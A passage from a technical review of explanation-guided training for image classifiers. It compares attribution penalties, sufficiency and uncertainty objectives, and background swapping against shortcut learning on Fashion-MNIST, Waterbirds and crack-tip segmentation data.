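Dembinsky and colleagues applied the VisFIS objectives to their images of Fashion-MNIST clothing, resized, rotated and placed at random on CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested three shortcuts, which were the coloured square in the corner, the subject of the background photograph, and a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training images. With ten kinds of clothing, a random shortcut would match in 10 per cent.

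They trained two architectures, a convolutional network (ResNet18) from scratch and a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. Each objective adds one term to the ordinary loss. Two of the terms change what the network sees:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sufficiency}} = \ell\big(f(x_{\text{obj}}),\, y\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uncertainty}} = D_{KL}\big(f(x_{\text{back}})\,\Vert\, U\big)$$

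Sufficiency trains the network to recognize the clothing in $x_{\text{obj}}$, a copy of the image with everything except the clothing replaced by the average background colour. Uncertainty trains it to give every class the same probability (the uniform distribution $U$) on $x_{\text{back}}$, a copy with the clothing covered.

The other two terms are attribution penalties. Let $\phi_i$ be the share of the total input gradient on pixel $i$, and let $E_i$ be 1 on the clothing and 0 elsewhere:

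$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}} = \sum_i (1-E_i)\,\phi_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{alignment}} = 1-\frac{\sum_i E_i\,\phi_i}{\lVert E\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

Invariance penalizes the share of attribution outside the clothing. Alignment penalizes any difference in pattern between the attributions and the clothing mask, so it also favours an even spread over the clothing.

| Attribution shares | Invariance penalty | Alignment penalty |
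|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The alignment penalty is almost the same in the last two rows, although only the last row has any attribution on the background. A network that concentrates on a distinctive collar would receive nearly as large a penalty as one that relies heavily on the background.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured four results separately. Robustness is accuracy when the shortcut is random. For reliance, they tested each network on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut. The clothing-only images have a plain background in the average colour. The shortcut-only images show the square or the tint on that same plain background, or the photograph with the clothing's place filled in. In these images the shortcut always matches the label, so a network could reach 100 per cent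 accuracy from it. The measure of reliance is

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy on each kind of image. A network with 70 per cent accuracy on clothing alone and 90 per cent on the shortcut alone would have $\Phi = -20$ points. Plausibility was mainly the share of attribution on the clothing, and fidelity was a score based on removing pixels.

### Better attributions or better behaviour

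The ordinary networks relied on the shortcuts as intended. With the coloured square, the convolutional network performed better using the square than using the clothing, even when the colour matched only half of the training labels. With the other two shortcuts, it depended mainly on the shortcut only when the shortcut correlated strongly with the labels.

The attribution penalties increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The objectives that changed the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Most of this gain came from the sufficiency objective when the shortcuts were squares or strongly correlated backgrounds. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and no objective produced a notable improvement on images without a shortcut.

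The 14 points are weak evidence about the networks. For input gradients, the share on the clothing is one minus the invariance penalty, so the measurement nearly repeats the training loss. Plausibility rose similarly under SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but the rise was smaller and less consistent under occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar gap in sentiment classifiers, where the guided attributions improved much more than most others.

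The gain in accuracy is probably small because a network can be insensitive to small changes around each of the ten colours and still change its answer from one colour to the next, as with the grey squares in Decoy MNIST. Sufficiency exposes the network to large changes by training it on complete images without the square, much as Heo and colleagues do with perturbed images.

Sufficiency also moved $\Phi$ towards the clothing more reliably than any other single objective. But this test favours it, because the clothing-only test images have the same plain backgrounds as its training images. Uncertainty has a similar advantage on the shortcut-only images, because it trains the network to make uncertain predictions when the clothing is missing. The network could still use the shortcut when the clothing is present. Accuracy with random shortcuts is fairer to all four objectives, because the test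 images contain both clothing and a shortcut.

Combining the four objectives helped with some squares, but often lowered accuracy on images with the original shortcut more than the single objectives did. In visual question answering, the combination had worked best. Dembinsky and colleagues tuned the weight for each objective separately, so a better combination may exist.

### Colour casts and falling fidelity

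No objective reliably corrected the colour cast. The tint covers the clothing as well as the background, so when sufficiency trains the network on an image of the clothing alone, the colour still predicts the label. The attribution penalties have the same problem. A network that identified a shirt only by the tint on its fabric would have all its attribution on the clothing and incur no invariance penalty. Invariance and alignment came closer to sufficiency here, mainly because sufficiency helped less. A designer could correct the colour cast by randomizing the tint in the training images, which requires knowing about the shortcut but doesn't require a mask.

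Fidelity did not follow the other three measures. To compute it, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in $n$ steps, once starting with the highest-scoring pixels and once with the lowest-scoring. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the predicted class is still the same after step $i$ of removing the highest-scoring pixels first, and 0 otherwise, and let $L_i$ be the same for the lowest-scoring pixels first. The score is

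$$\sum_{i} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1-\tfrac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

so early steps count most. Suppose there are four steps, with weights of 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. A network relies on the coloured square, and its attributions rank the square first. Its prediction changes at the first step from the top but survives three steps from the bottom, for a score of 1.55. A second network relies on the whole garment. If its prediction survives one step from the top, the score falls to 0.55, even if the attributions rank its pixels just as accurately.

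Better behaviour could lower the fidelity score because evidence spread over a garment is harder to remove than a small square. Dembinsky and colleagues give another explanation for why fidelity fell with the combined objective when the squares matched 95 per cent of the labels. Accuracy with random squares rose, and both the network's reliance and the attributions shifted to the clothing. They suggest that the attributions shifted further than the behaviour, and so no longer showed how much the network still relied on the square.

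That explanation fits sufficiency less well, because sufficiency doesn't act on attributions. With strongly correlated backgrounds, sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance but lowered fidelity under all six attribution methods. Its training images may have accustomed the network to plain patches like those that replace the removed pixels. But plain patches are probably not the whole reason, because the overall conclusions were similar when Dembinsky and colleagues added noise to the pixels instead of replacing them.

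The size of these effects is specific to the experiment. The images are synthetic, and both attribution penalties acted on input gradients, so a penalty on another type of attribution might have changed behaviour more. For the main results, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. This choice favours every objective, and it would be impossible for someone whose data all contain the shortcut.

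Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested several corrections under that restriction, including a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the shortcut. They had little data, and the validation images contained the same strong shortcut, with too few exceptions to tune the methods reliably. The most consistently effective method added altered copies of the training images to break the link between shortcut and label.

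### Backgrounds that never vary

Sufficiency leaves the original images in the training data, so the shortcut still helps the network fit them. Swapping the backgrounds stops the shortcut from helping. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a small network to find the object in each image, filled in the background behind it and pasted the objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds. They needed only 287 annotated images for Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land.

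In the harder version of the test, no training images broke this rule. Worst-group accuracy was 33.4 per cent with ordinary training and 92.2 per cent with swapped backgrounds. An earlier method by Chang and colleagues, which trains on images with either the background or the object replaced, reached 79.1 per cent even though it had a mask for every image. Roder and Schweighofer did not test an attribution penalty.

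Attribution penalties can also work on this kind of data. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) rewarded the share of positive attribution inside a box around the bird. On a version of Waterbirds where every training bird appeared on its usual background, a small number of boxes was enough to improve accuracy when the backgrounds changed. The loss doesn't require attribution to be spread evenly within the box, so the network can use any features there. Some of the networks were B-cos networks, which compute each output by multiplying the input by weights that depend on the input. Their attributions are therefore the exact contributions to that output, although the weights could be different on another background.

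### A target from fracture mechanics

A mask around a shirt or a bird shows where the object is, but not which of its features identify it. In some scientific problems, theory can supply a more informative target. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how each point on its surface moved. Ordinary networks had high attribution scores along the path of the crack, where the measurements contain errors. In fracture theory, the stress in the surrounding metal rises towards the tip, with a leading term proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$ at a distance $r$, so the stress field contains information about where the tip is.

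Talies and colleagues calculated the stress field for each sample and used it as the target for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The penalty was the same kind as in alignment. One target was 1 wherever the stress was high and 0 elsewhere, and another faded gradually. As controls, they used two misleading targets in the corners of the image. They trained ten networks for each target.

In the table, lower is better for the validation loss and for the last column, which gives the results of a removal test of fidelity before and after training with the penalty. Reliability is the share of 102 samples from a different experiment on which the network marked exactly one connected region.

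| Target | Validation loss | Reliability | Fidelity test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Stress field, two values | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51, 0.36 |
| Stress field, gradual | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47, 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47, 0.59 |
| Two corners, gradual | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52, 0.55 |

Both versions of the stress field improved the validation loss and the fidelity of the attributions. The networks could satisfy these targets by using the stress field more, which also helped them find the tip. With the corner targets, the attributions moved towards the corners and their fidelity declined, but the predictions did not get worse. This suggests that the penalty changed the attributions more than it changed the evidence the networks used.

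But a physically correct target did not guarantee better results on new data. The gradual stress field lowered reliability from 0.86 to 0.67, with large differences between runs, while the two-valued version raised it to 0.94. Reliability also doesn't measure whether the marked region is in the right place, because the samples from the other experiment had no labels. Talies and colleagues acknowledge that problems that offer such a useful target are hard to find.
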